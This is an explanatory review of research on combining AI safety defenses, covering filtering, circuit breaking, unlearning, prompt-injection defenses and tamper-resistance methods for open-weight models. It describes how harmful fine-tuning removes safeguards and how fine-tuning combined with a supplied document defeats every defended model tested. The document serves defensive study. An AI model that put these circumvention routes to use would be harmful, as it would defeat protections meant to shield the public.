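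Tuning doesn't always resolve a conflict between defenses. In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) combined ownership checks with defenses that protect privacy or guard against manipulated inputs. Several pairs conflicted, and relaxing their settings didn't let both defenses work well.

Duddu and colleagues found that checking for the two causes of conflict predicted whether defenses were compatible better than the common rule of thumb that defenses are compatible if they act at different stages. Huang and colleagues had a similar expectation to this rule for Vaccine and Lisa. Duddu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on compatible and conflicting combinations, so guessing would score 50%. Checking for the two causes scored 90% on eight combinations from earlier studies and 86% on 30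 new ones, while the rule scored 40% and 36%.

### Fifteen pairs in Landseer

In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs defenses in many combinations and compares the results. They used it on a small image classifier to test 15 pairs of defenses from earlier studies, and eight of the pairs conflicted. The result agreed with at least one earlier study for 13 pairs and contradicted at least one for three. One pair counts in both groups because the earlier studies disagreed about it.

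The conflicts involved these defenses:

- *Adversarial training* uses images with small changes designed to fool the model.
- *Differential privacy* adds noise to hide whether a particular record was in the training data.
- *Fingerprinting* identifies stolen copies by how the model naturally behaves, without planting a pattern.
- *Explanation tools* estimate which parts of an input led to the model's answer.
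- *Watermarking* and *backdoor removal* work as described above.

| Conflicting pair, in order of use | Earlier studies |
|---|---|
| Watermarking, adversarial training | Two found a conflict |
| Watermarking, backdoor removal | One found a conflict |
| Adversarial training, backdoor removal | One found a conflict |
| Adversarial training, differential privacy | Two found a conflict |
| Differential privacy, protection against altered images | One found a conflict |
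| Adversarial training, fingerprinting | One found a conflict, two did not |
| Adversarial training, explanation tools | One found no conflict |
| Differential privacy, fingerprinting | Two found no conflict |

All eight conflicts are between defenses at different stages. The only pair that shares a stage, fingerprinting and explanation tools, is compatible. Protection against altered images appears in six of the eight conflicts and in none of the seven compatible pairs. One reason is that adversarial training suppresses the pattern a watermark relies on. It may also shift the boundaries between image classes in a way that helps attackers identify which records were in the training data.

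Some of the disagreements probably come from what each study measured. Szyller and Asokan found that fingerprints survived differential privacy, but they judged differential privacy by the model's accuracy. Sharma and colleagues measured how well an attacker could identify training records, and found a conflict. A study can miss a conflict if it doesn't properly test both defenses.

When each defense is applied still matters, but differently from what the rule of thumb suggests. Removing backdoors after adversarial training caused a conflict, but removing suspicious data before it improved both defenses.

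Testing every pair of defenses isn't enough either. When Sharma and colleagues used only watermarking and the removal of suspicious data, both before training, the order of the two made no difference. But once they added adversarial training or backdoor removal, removing the suspicious data first generally worked better.

Some of the milder conflicts may be noise. Sharma and colleagues counted changes of 2% or more, but accepted differences of up to 3% as normal variation when reproducing published results.

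### Conflicts between defenses in language models

A provider may add a defense long after release, for example when someone asks it to remove their personal data from a model. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, tested what such an update does to protection that is already there. They used six small open models and two defenses each for safety, privacy and fairness. Applying every defense after each of the four that target a different risk gave 144 tests. They measured how much of the first defense's benefit the second one undid:

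share undone = (risk after both − risk after the first) ÷ (risk before either − risk after the first)

All three risks in this formula are the kind the first defense targets. A share of 1 means the protection is gone, and a negative share means the second defense strengthened it.

In 57 of the 144 tests, the second defense reduced the risk it was meant to reduce but increased the risk targeted by the first. That count includes very small increases, and each test was a single training run. In 26 of the 57, the second defense undid less than a tenth of the first one's benefit.

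CAT is a safety method that trains the model against small worst-case changes to its input, much as Vaccine does with activations. When CAT followed a fairness defense, it undid between 19% and 72% of the fairness gain. This happened with both fairness defenses on all six models, which is too consistent to dismiss as chance.

Other results depended heavily on the model. Making a model forget private data after training it to prefer safe answers undid 70% of the safety gain on the smaller Gemma model but made the larger one even safer.

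To look for a cause, Meng and colleagues found directions in the models' activations that affect each risk, then measured how far each defense moved the activations along the first defense's direction:

a = u · (h₁ − h₀)

b = u · (h₂ − h₁)

Here u is the direction, and h₀, h₁ and h₂ are the activations before either defense, after the first, and after both. If a and b have opposite signs, the second defense is reversing the first one's change. Protection weakened in eight of the 11 cases examined, and in those the second defense mostly moved the activations back. In the other three, both defenses moved the activations the same way.

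Penalizing backward movement largely solved the problem in the six conflicts tested. The first defense kept all of its benefit, and the second kept at least 97% of its own. Unlike Lisa's proximal term, this penalty leaves the second defense free to make changes that don't undo the first. All six cases were chosen by hand, so the penalty may not work as well elsewhere.

### The order of unlearning, editing and compression

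*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested 417 combinations of three kinds of change to a model, mostly on Llama-3-8B. Unlearning removes hazardous knowledge, editing corrects individual facts, and compression reduces the computing resources needed to run a model by deleting weights or storing them less precisely.

The effect of order depended on the unlearning method. Gradient difference trains the model away from hazardous text while preserving its predictions on other text. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined it with editing by ordinary fine-tuning, the edits scored 0.99 out of 1 in one order and 0.32 in the other. With RMU, which scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, changing the order moved the score by only 0.01.

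Compressing a model tended to weaken the other changes made to it. When a quarter of the weights were deleted and gradient difference was used for unlearning, the order of the two steps changed accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge by 17 or 22 percentage points, depending on how the weights to delete were chosen. Unlearning first worked better. Editing usually worked better after weights were deleted. Of the two methods that store weights less precisely, one worked better before editing and the other after it.

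These problems did not show up on a general knowledge test. For one combination of editing and weight deletion on Llama, reversing the order changed the edit score by 0.24 but barely changed the general knowledge score. On two other models, the same reversal hardly affected the edits.

RMU and a precise editing method worked well together even when both altered the same layers, so keeping changes in separate parts of the network didn't explain which methods were compatible. Kolbeinsson and colleagues think precision matters more, because a precise method affects only the knowledge it targets.

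Antidote repairs a model after harmful fine-tuning by removing the weights most important to harmful answers. One of the compression methods uses a similar importance score to remove the least important weights. Compressing a repaired model could weaken the repair or an earlier defense, so the provider should test the model again afterward.

### The cost of stacking defenses

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how stacking defenses affects a model's ordinary work. It studied prompt injection, not fine-tuning. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, file or message so that an AI agent reads and follows them. The defenses filter text or restrict the agent's tools without changing the model's weights.

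Chen and colleagues tested 13 defenses in 65 ordered arrangements, alone and in stacks of up to four. These are the results for no defense, one pair and one stack of four:

| Defenses | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 80.0% |
| Two | 0.4% | 77.5% |
| Four | 0.0% | 5.0% |

The pair of defenses, which marks outside text as untrusted and limits which tools the agent can use, let through 1 of 240 attacks. The four-defense stack stopped all 240, but the agent completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. An agent that can hardly do anything is also hard to hijack, so the perfect security score is little evidence of how well the defenses recognize attacks.

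The larger stack was no safer than the pair against attacks that Chen and colleagues designed for each set of defenses. Both let through 8 of 100.

Of the 38 ordinary tasks the stack failed, it failed 30 because the defenses disrupted each other, six because of a single defense, and two for unclear reasons.

In one task, an agent had to copy the title "Help me" into a file. One defense added markers to the title to show that it came from outside. A second defense, which removes commands hidden in text, normally ignores text shorter than eight characters. The markers made the title long enough to check, so the second defense deleted "Help" as a command and the agent wrote only "me". Running the second defense first solved the problem.

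Better communication between defenses helped the four-defense stack. When Chen and colleagues kept a record of where each piece of cleaned text came from, the stack completed 35% of ordinary tasks and still stopped every attack in the standard test. This completion rate was a large improvement, but less than half the pair's.

Fine-tuning defenses can produce the same illusion of safety, as Vaccine with EWC did at its strongest setting.

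### Testing a combination

Much of the order in which defenses are applied depends on their stages, since a provider can't repair a model before fine-tuning it. When two defenses share a stage, developers can choose the order. For example, they could apply Vaccine before Booster, apply Booster before Vaccine, or merge the two, as VaccineBooster does. A fair comparison would test all three arrangements with the same amount of safety training and measure every risk on the finished models.

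*Defenses at Odds* reports that applying RMU after safety training undid 31% of the safety gain on the smallest Llama model. In the opposite order, safety training slightly improved RMU's privacy protection. These results concern different risks, so they don't settle which order is better. To choose between them, a provider would need the final safety and privacy scores for both orders.

Even a single defense can change risks it doesn't target. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 defended models for such changes. Of 166 comparisons, 77.1% showed a statistically significant change, usually for the worse. Direct questions didn't reveal some of the increases in risk, but attempts to extract private training data did. A provider therefore needs to test each kind of safety separately, including with strong attacks.

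Combining the results into one number can hide these differences. The VaccineBooster researchers calculated a "resilience" score from refusals and a count of harmful keywords. Booster scored 82, while two runs of VaccineBooster with identical settings scored 72 and 81. The keyword count can penalize a good refusal, because words such as "illegal" and "harmful" raise the count. The researchers decided not to rank the methods by this score.

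Benign performance also needs more than one measure. Fine-tune accuracy would show whether the travel agency's model still sorts messages correctly, but not whether it has started refusing harmless questions about canceling a trip. The provider should measure both accuracy and these refusals before and after adding each defense.

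## Pretraining data filtering combined with circuit breaking

When a developer publishes a model's weights, every defense has to be in them already. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested two such defenses. The first, data filtering, removes dangerous material from the pretraining data so the model never learns it. The second, circuit breaking, changes the trained model so that its internal processing breaks down on dangerous topics.

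Most of the researchers came from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds and studies open models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They found that data filtering and circuit breaking together resisted a wider range of attacks than either did alone, but one combination of two attacks defeated every model they tried it on.

### How the filter works

The filter looks for text about dangerous biology in two stages:

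1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms. It keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which is more than 90% of the data.
2. A classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, reads the remaining documents and removes those it rates as dangerous.

The filter removes a document only if both stages flag it, so the second stage lets the filter keep some documents that the first flagged by mistake. In one test, the word search caught 98% of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant. The classifier also makes mistakes, such as removing a Wikipedia article about a 2020 college basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19.

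O'Brien and colleagues compared two main versions of the filter. The strong filter removes every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% to 9% of the data, without using the classifier. The weak filter does the same for most of the data but uses the classifier on the higher-quality material at the end of pretraining, where it removes about 5%. Even the version that used the classifier throughout increased training compute by less than 1%.

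### How circuit breaking works

Circuit breaking trains small add-ons at six depths in the network. Let h(x) be the original model's activations for a text x, and h′(x) the activations after the change. In simplified form, the training minimizes the sum of two terms:

‖h′(x) − h(x)‖², averaged over harmless texts

max(0, cos(h′(x), h(x))), averaged over harmful texts

The first term preserves how the model processes harmless text. The cosine in the second term is 1 when the old and new activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Reducing the cosine turns the activations for harmful text away from their usual direction, so later layers can't use them. RepNoise has a similar aim but pushes the activations toward random noise.

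Latent adversarial training is an optional addition that makes the change harder to undo. At each training step, the algorithm searches for a shift in the activations that brings the unwanted answers back, then trains the model to suppress those answers despite the shift. Vaccine also trains against worst-case shifts, but does so to preserve safe answers.

### The models and the test questions

To test a pretraining filter, researchers have to train models from scratch, which few groups outside large companies can afford. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models had the same design and training settings, so any differences between them should come from the defenses.

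The test questions came from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice biology test whose questions stand in for dangerous knowledge but aren't dangerous. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. Three other models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the answer choices alone, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped those as too easy to guess and kept the other 868. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

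These scores measure a model's knowledge, while a harmful score measures how often it complies with harmful requests. The models had no safety training, so they had no refusals for fine-tuning to remove. In this study, a fine-tuning attack succeeds if it gives a model the knowledge that the defenses had removed or blocked.

### Direct questions

EleutherAI's page for the released models, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, lists scores for each defense and combination. Lower scores are safer in the two biology columns, and the general ability score is the average of four standard tests.

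| Defense | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |
| Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |
| Weak filter and circuit breaking | 25.5% | 26.8% | 56.5% |
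| Weak filter and circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | 30.0% | 23.9% | 58.0% |
| Strong filter and circuit breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% | 52.6% |
| Strong filter and circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | 27.8% | 24.0% | 56.6% |

A multiplicative prediction should count only the points above 25%, the score expected from guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, the undefended model scores 18.0 points above guessing. The weak filter alone leaves 9.0 of those points and circuit breaking alone leaves 4.5, so the two together should leave 2.2, for a score of 27.2%. The measured score was 25.5%. When latent adversarial training replaces circuit breaking, the predicted score is 26.2%, but the measured score was 30.0%, which is worse than latent adversarial training without the filter.

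Neither gap is strong evidence that the layers help or hinder each other, because each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Circuit breaking alone brings the model's score on direct questions close to chance, which leaves little room to measure what a second layer adds.

The drop in general ability from combining them is easier to see. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the strong filter lowered the score by 1.7 points and circuit breaking lowered it by 1.3, but the two together lowered it by 5.5. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the filter alone made almost no difference, circuit breaking lowered the score by 5.3 points, and the two together lowered it by 7.7. Latent adversarial training reduced the pair's loss on MMLU to 2.8 points and eliminated it on HellaSwag.

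### Fine-tuning attacks

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 24,000 research papers that experts had selected as relevant to the test. The attack ran for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, longer than the attacks in any earlier study they compared.

The filtered models learned some of the missing material but still scored below the original unfiltered model. Circuit breaking was much less resistant. According to EleutherAI's article *Deep Ignorance*, a small amount of the same training brought the score back to that of the undefended model.

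Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't raise the filtered models' scores. This is probably because circuit breaking only blocks access to knowledge that is still in the weights, so even unrelated training can restore that access. Filtering leaves much less knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to teach the model what is missing.

The filter counts as successful partly because the standard is modest. EleutherAI calls a model tamper-resistant if it still scores below the undefended model after the attack, and does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. Extra training steps cost little, and O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main obstacle is more likely to be finding suitable data. They note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. This obstacle would do little to stop an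 attacker who already has the data.

For the conference version of the paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) also fine-tuned models on 80,000 documents that the filter had removed. This raised scores less than fine-tuning on the research papers did, and the filtered model again resisted the attack. The researchers expect the attack would be stronger with all the removed data.

### Which layer covers which threat

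The researchers also tried attacks that don't change the model's weights. A few-shot prompt puts 16 solved examples before the question. An optimized prompt begins with text an algorithm chose to elicit correct answers. An activation attack changes the model's internal activity while it runs. In the supplied-document test, the model gets a short scientific abstract that contains the answer.

| Threat | Filter alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
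|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Near guessing in one format, partial protection in the other | Near guessing | Near guessing |
| Few-shot prompt | Some protection | More than the filter | More than either alone |
| Optimized prompt | More than circuit breaking, on average | Less than the filter | Similar to the filter |
| Attack on activations | Good in one format, weak in the other | Better than the filter on multiple choice, with latent adversarial training | More than either alone |
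| Harmless fine-tuning | Holds | Fails quickly | Not reported |
| Fine-tuning on relevant papers | Score rises but stays below the undefended model's | Fails quickly | At most slightly better than the filter |
| Supplied document | Little protection | Not reported | Holds |
| Fine-tuning and a supplied document | Fails | Not reported | Fails |

Filtering is the main protection against fine-tuning, and circuit breaking is the main protection against supplied documents. A filtered model can still use information in a document, and when given an abstract containing the answer, it did almost as well as the unfiltered model. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even with the abstract, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of the topic wherever the information comes from.

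The supplied-document comparison includes an undefended model, filtered models, and filtered models with circuit breaking, but no model with only circuit breaking. It therefore shows that circuit breaking adds protection beyond what filtering provides, but not whether circuit breaking would work equally well without filtering.

### Fine-tuning and a supplied document together

O'Brien and colleagues also combined the two threats by giving fine-tuned models the document. None of the models they tested resisted. The results for the separate threats suggest why:

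1. Fine-tuning disables circuit breaking but leaves most of the filter's protection in place.
2. The document supplies the knowledge that the filter kept out.
3. Circuit breaking would have stopped the model from using the document, but it no longer works.

The same reasoning works with sets. Let W be the set of layers that still work under a given threat:

W(fine-tuning) = {filter}

W(document) = {circuit breaking}

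W(both) = W(fine-tuning) ∩ W(document) = ∅

Data filtering and circuit breaking together pass the test for each threat alone because one of the two defenses still works. Neither defense withstands both threats, so the combination fails when the threats occur together.

A table of single threats can't show this because every row starts with an undamaged model. It records whether a threat succeeds, but not whether it disables a defense the model needs against another threat. The table's six attacks other than the combined one form 15 pairs. A developer would have to test each pair, sometimes in both orders, to rule out similar gaps.

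A failure correlation measured on the separate threats would be misleading in the same way. It would make the filter and circuit breaking look like a nearly ideal pair, since each is strong where the other is weak. But neither defense stops the combined attack, which anyone who holds the weights can use.

The same failure might happen by accident. A company could fine-tune the model on its own harmless documents, which would disable circuit breaking, and then connect it to a search tool. The remaining defense, data filtering, wouldn't stop the model from using dangerous material that the tool found. Researchers could check this by running the document test after harmless fine-tuning.

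### Wider coverage and redundancy

A second defense can widen coverage by stopping threats that the first misses, and it can add redundancy by stopping the same threats in case one defense fails. Circuit breaking mostly widened the coverage of data filtering. It added little redundancy against fine-tuning, the threat for which developers of open-weight models most need a backup.

Having several defenses against each threat might not protect a model from both threats at once. Suppose a model has four defenses, two that withstand only fine-tuning and two that withstand only supplied documents. Either threat alone leaves two defenses working, but the combination leaves none. The model needs at least one defense that withstands both, such as a form of circuit breaking that survives fine-tuning. EleutherAI likewise calls for methods that resist tampering and stop a model from reasoning about dangerous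 information it receives.

A company that hosts fine-tuning has more options. It could apply circuit breaking after the customer's training ends, so the training can't undo it, or check documents before the model reads them.

How much the supplied-document threat matters is also disputed. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a model with a search tool would give an attacker limited extra help, since the attacker could use the same tool directly. O'Brien, the lead author, has since changed his mind, writing in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026) that this view relied too much on the chatbots of the time. He can already program, but he now gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that automate his experiments. If models can do much of the work of applying a document, access to the document is no longer the main limit. He now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models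 and worries that the original paper was too optimistic.

### Training on false documents

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about dangerous biology to a filtered model. They expected this to make the model even harder to retrain on the subject than filtering alone would.

They had a language model rewrite the research papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert probably wouldn't notice, and the other was altered so heavily that parts of it made no sense. They then mixed the rewritten papers into the last phase of pretraining.

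In one question format, the false papers slightly slowed learning during the fine-tuning attack. Otherwise they did not improve on filtering alone, and they often raised the model's score on the biology questions.

The false papers may have made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better, even though they shouldn't teach correct facts. If the models improved at guessing without learning anything dangerous, the problem may lie partly in the test. The researchers also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced scattered errors instead of a consistent set of false beliefs. An earlier small experiment by Anthropic was more successful, so better-designed documents might still work.

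### Knowledge and willingness to help

Filtering seems much less effective against unwanted behavior than against unwanted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another research group, one of them trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. Filtering made the model only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning and much more vulnerable to few-shot prompts. Circuit breaking helped on both models.

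O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a filter can remove most of the sources. Rudeness and willingness to comply with harmful requests don't depend on such facts, and a model can learn them from almost any source. This explanation fits their results but is still a hypothesis.

A pretraining filter won't keep a customer's harmful fine-tuning data from removing a model's refusals, but it may leave the model with less dangerous knowledge to share once they are gone. It would therefore help more with requests for specialized science than with requests for threats or abuse, which need little special knowledge.

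### Later work and larger models

Developers have since applied filtering to much larger models. Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, more than 400 times the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by November 4, 2026.

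According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, which cites Reuters, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the environments where the model learns by trial and error. The filtered model scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. The filtered model still outperformed Moonshot's previous model.

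The reduction is small for a defense that is supposed to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Hacking may be harder to filter out than specialized biology because it shares so much with ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to preserve. A very capable model may also infer some of what the filter removed. The two scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and they don't measure what happens after fine-tuning.

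Anthropic tested filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by training pairs of models on the same number of examples, one with the filter and one without. O'Brien considers the results broadly similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*, but notes that they are hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI.

Evidence from models trained on biological data is less encouraging. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a study in which harmful knowledge persisted in models despite filtering, and researchers could recover it by fine-tuning the models or examining their internal activity.

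None of these accounts reports a test of filtering combined with circuit breaking. The best evidence therefore still comes from 6.9-billion-parameter models, which had no instruction training and scored below other open models of similar size. A larger model might learn more from each document during fine-tuning and make better use of a document in its prompt, so the combined attack could be even more effective against it.

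## Fifteen open-weight defenses with a shared limit

Fine-tuning quickly disabled circuit breaking in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. Researchers have proposed many other open-weight defenses that are meant to survive fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) compares fifteen of them and argues that they share a limit. Each prepares the model for a restricted attacker, but nothing prevents a real attacker from training for longer after the model is released.

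If they are right, the attacker's training budget (the number of training steps) is a shared cause of failure. A developer could then add a second defense and still have the same long training run defeat both.

### Earlier tests of durability

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) requires safeguards in open-weight models to survive adversarial fine-tuning, but few have done so. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which trains a model against simulated runs of harmful fine-tuning, and concluded that it was the first method to hold up in the paper's own tests. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues then retested TAR and RepNoise. According to Zloczower and colleagues, changing the random seed, training program, schedule or dataset was enough to overturn the original conclusions.

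In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked eight methods for removing dangerous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Within 16 training steps, fine-tuning recovered more than 30 percentage points of accuracy against every method that had kept the model useful. TAR resisted eight of nine fine-tuning attacks, but the resulting model often had difficulty writing fluently.

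*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise finds that attackers can consistently undo the leading methods within dozens of steps. Hossain and colleagues, who cite the same review, write that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best result from outside testers is several hundred.

Qi and colleagues changed the details of the attack. Zloczower and colleagues kept the attack the same and only let it run longer.

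### Blocking harmful training or making it destructive

An attacker usually wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable enough to be useful. A defense can try to stop the model from complying or from remaining useful.

Zloczower and colleagues use the term *anchoring* for defenses that make harmful training ineffective, so that the model's error on harmful answers stays high. Twelve of the fifteen work mainly this way, including Vaccine, Booster and RepNoise.

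The other three rely on *self-destruction*, which lets harmful training proceed but makes it ruin the model's general abilities. CTRAP, for example, simulates one harmful training step and trains the resulting model to output a fixed error word in ordinary conversation. SDD trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but unrelated text. Harmful fine-tuning has to undo that training, and doing so should also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

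### Four templates

All fifteen defenses build on ordinary safety training. Let A(w) be the error this training reduces, which covers both refusing harmful requests and handling ordinary ones well. Let C(w) be the error on ordinary tasks alone, and h(w) the error on harmful answers. Each defense adds one of four things to the training.

*A protected neighborhood.* The model should stay safe after any change δ from a limited set Δ:

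minimize over w: [maximum of A(w + δ) for all δ in Δ] + λC(w)

The change can be to the weights or, as in Vaccine, to the activations. Training gives no assurance about changes outside Δ.

*Removed information.* The model should keep nothing that harmful training could build on:

minimize over w: A(w) − βh(w) + αP(w)

P(w) measures how much usable structure remains in the activations on harmful text. RepNoise lowers it by pushing those activations toward noise.

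*A simulated attack.* The model should still behave as intended after a practice attack, which changes its weights from w to w′:

minimize over w: A(w) + λR(w′)

R is a penalty on the attacked model. Booster simulates one step of the attack, while TAR simulates many. CTRAP uses the same formula, but its penalty is lowest when the attacked model has become useless.

*A trained link between harm and usefulness.* Progress on harmful answers should make the model worse at everything else:

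minimize over w: A(w) + K(w)

In SEAM, K includes the cosine similarity between the gradients of the harmful and ordinary errors. Minimizing this similarity makes the gradients point in opposite directions, so a step that lowers one error raises the other.

| Template | Defenses | Where the protection may end |
|---|---|---|
| Protected neighborhood | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | Beyond the size of change used in training |
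| Removed information | RepNoise, KT-IPA | When training builds new internal features |
| Simulated attack | Booster, Antibody, MLAC, TAR, CTRAP, KT-IPA | Beyond the length of the practice attack |
| Trained link | SEAM, SDD | When further training breaks the link |

KT-IPA combines two templates. AntiDote, which is unrelated to the Antidote repair, is uncertain in its placement because Zloczower and colleagues list it under protected neighborhoods but also describe it as a simulated attack. These two templates overlap, since Booster's short simulated step is also one particular small change to the weights, so two defenses with different labels may protect much the same region.

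### Seventy-two defended runs

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defenses: Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning from the first template, Booster and CTRAP from the third, and SDD from the fourth. They applied each defense to four open models (Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β) and attacked every defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They also attacked the undefended models in the same way.

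Each attack trained the model for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, or 3,375 steps in total. The researchers tested the model at 21 checkpoints. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a grading model that rates how useful each answer is for the harmful request, from 0 to 1. They measured capability with 600 multiple-choice questions from four standard tests.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness increased by 0.372 on average, with a range from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs it rose during the first pass, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so the defenses often delayed the increase only briefly.

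A defense that prevented most of the harm would still let the score rise above the release level, so comparing the final scores with those of the undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defenses made almost no difference to the final score. The six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

Other runs at the highest learning rate ended differently:

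| Defense and model | Harmfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

VAA trains hardest on the kinds of safety examples the model learns least well. After the attack on Qwen3, the model scored at about chance on the capability questions. This is a partial success for the defense, although VAA was meant to stabilize the model's behavior rather than destroy its capabilities.

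VAA on Zephyr is the only clear case of a defense holding, and it held at all three learning rates. However, the defended model started with a lower capability than the undefended one, 0.425 compared with 0.664. Some of its low harmfulness could come from weak answers, since StrongREJECT gives useless answers low scores. VAA also failed on Llama-3.1, so the result doesn't hold across models.

Each run used a single random seed and the same harmful dataset. The researchers also tuned four of the defenses partly on the capability questions they later used to test them. These weaknesses make small differences between defenses unreliable, but they don't explain why six different methods ended at nearly the same score on Llama-3.1.

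### Removed information

None of the six defenses belongs to the removed-information template. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that this template has its own limit, because removing information controls what a model reveals at release but not how quickly it learns afterward. In their mathematical example, the released model contains no information about the harmful task, yet it recovers the harmful behavior in one training step.

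The same model can exist in many equivalent forms, with different weights but identical answers, and some forms learn faster than others. Rosati and colleagues rewrote two of the *Deep Ignorance* models this way and fine-tuned them for 293 steps on the WMDP-Bio test:

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
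| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

They conclude that the filter's apparent resistance comes from the form of the weights. The results support a weaker conclusion, that an easy change that doesn't affect the model's answers removed much of the filter's advantage. The original tests didn't include this change. On new questions, the faster filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, though that gap is hard to interpret because there were only three runs and they varied by several points. The attack was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study.

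### Why two defenses may fail together

Zloczower and colleagues did not test combinations of defenses, so a common cause of failure is only an inference from how the defenses failed individually. The inference is strongest for defenses built on the same template, such as Vaccine and VAA. Both protect the model against small changes, and a long training run can move it beyond both protected regions. Adding the second defense would then help mainly if its region were larger or covered different directions.

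Vaccine and SDD are a more promising pair because they fail in different ways. Training longer to overcome Vaccine would also give SDD more time to damage the attacker's model. But both defenses are applied only before the attack begins, and both failed on Llama-3.1 within 3,375 steps.

If both defenses fail against every attack, f₁ and f₂ are 1, the square root in the formula is zero, and the joint failure rate is 1 whatever the failure correlation ρ is. Choosing defenses with a low correlation therefore helps only at training budgets where at least one of them stops some attacks.

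Interactions could still make a pair of defenses stronger than either one alone, as with Booster and Lisa. Researchers could test this by running the same long attack on each defense alone and on the pair, and recording harmfulness and capability throughout.

### Whether delays add or multiply

The best counterargument is that a delay is useful even if the defense eventually fails. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) argues that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally harmful. Several modest delays might then add up to a serious obstacle for the attacker.

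Suppose an undefended model complies with harmful requests after 20 steps of harmful training. With defense A alone it takes 60 steps, and with B alone it takes 100. The result for the pair depends on how the delays combine:

| How the delays combine | Calculation | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| They overlap completely | The larger of 60 and 100 | 100 |
| They add | 20 + 40 + 80 | 140 |
| They multiply | 20 × 3 × 5 | 300 |

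None of these would outlast the 3,375 steps in the experiment. If delays multiply, five defenses as good as A would be enough, since 20 × 3⁵ is 4,860 steps, but if delays add, the developer would need 84 of them.

There is some theoretical support for multiplication. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, treat resistance as the number of steps k that training needs. For ordinary gradient descent, they use this bound:

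k ≥ (L × d)² ÷ ε²

L limits how sharply the error surface can bend, d is the distance from the released weights to the ones the attacker wants, and ε is how close to finished the training must be. A defense that doubled either L or d would quadruple the bound, and combining one of each would multiply it by 16.

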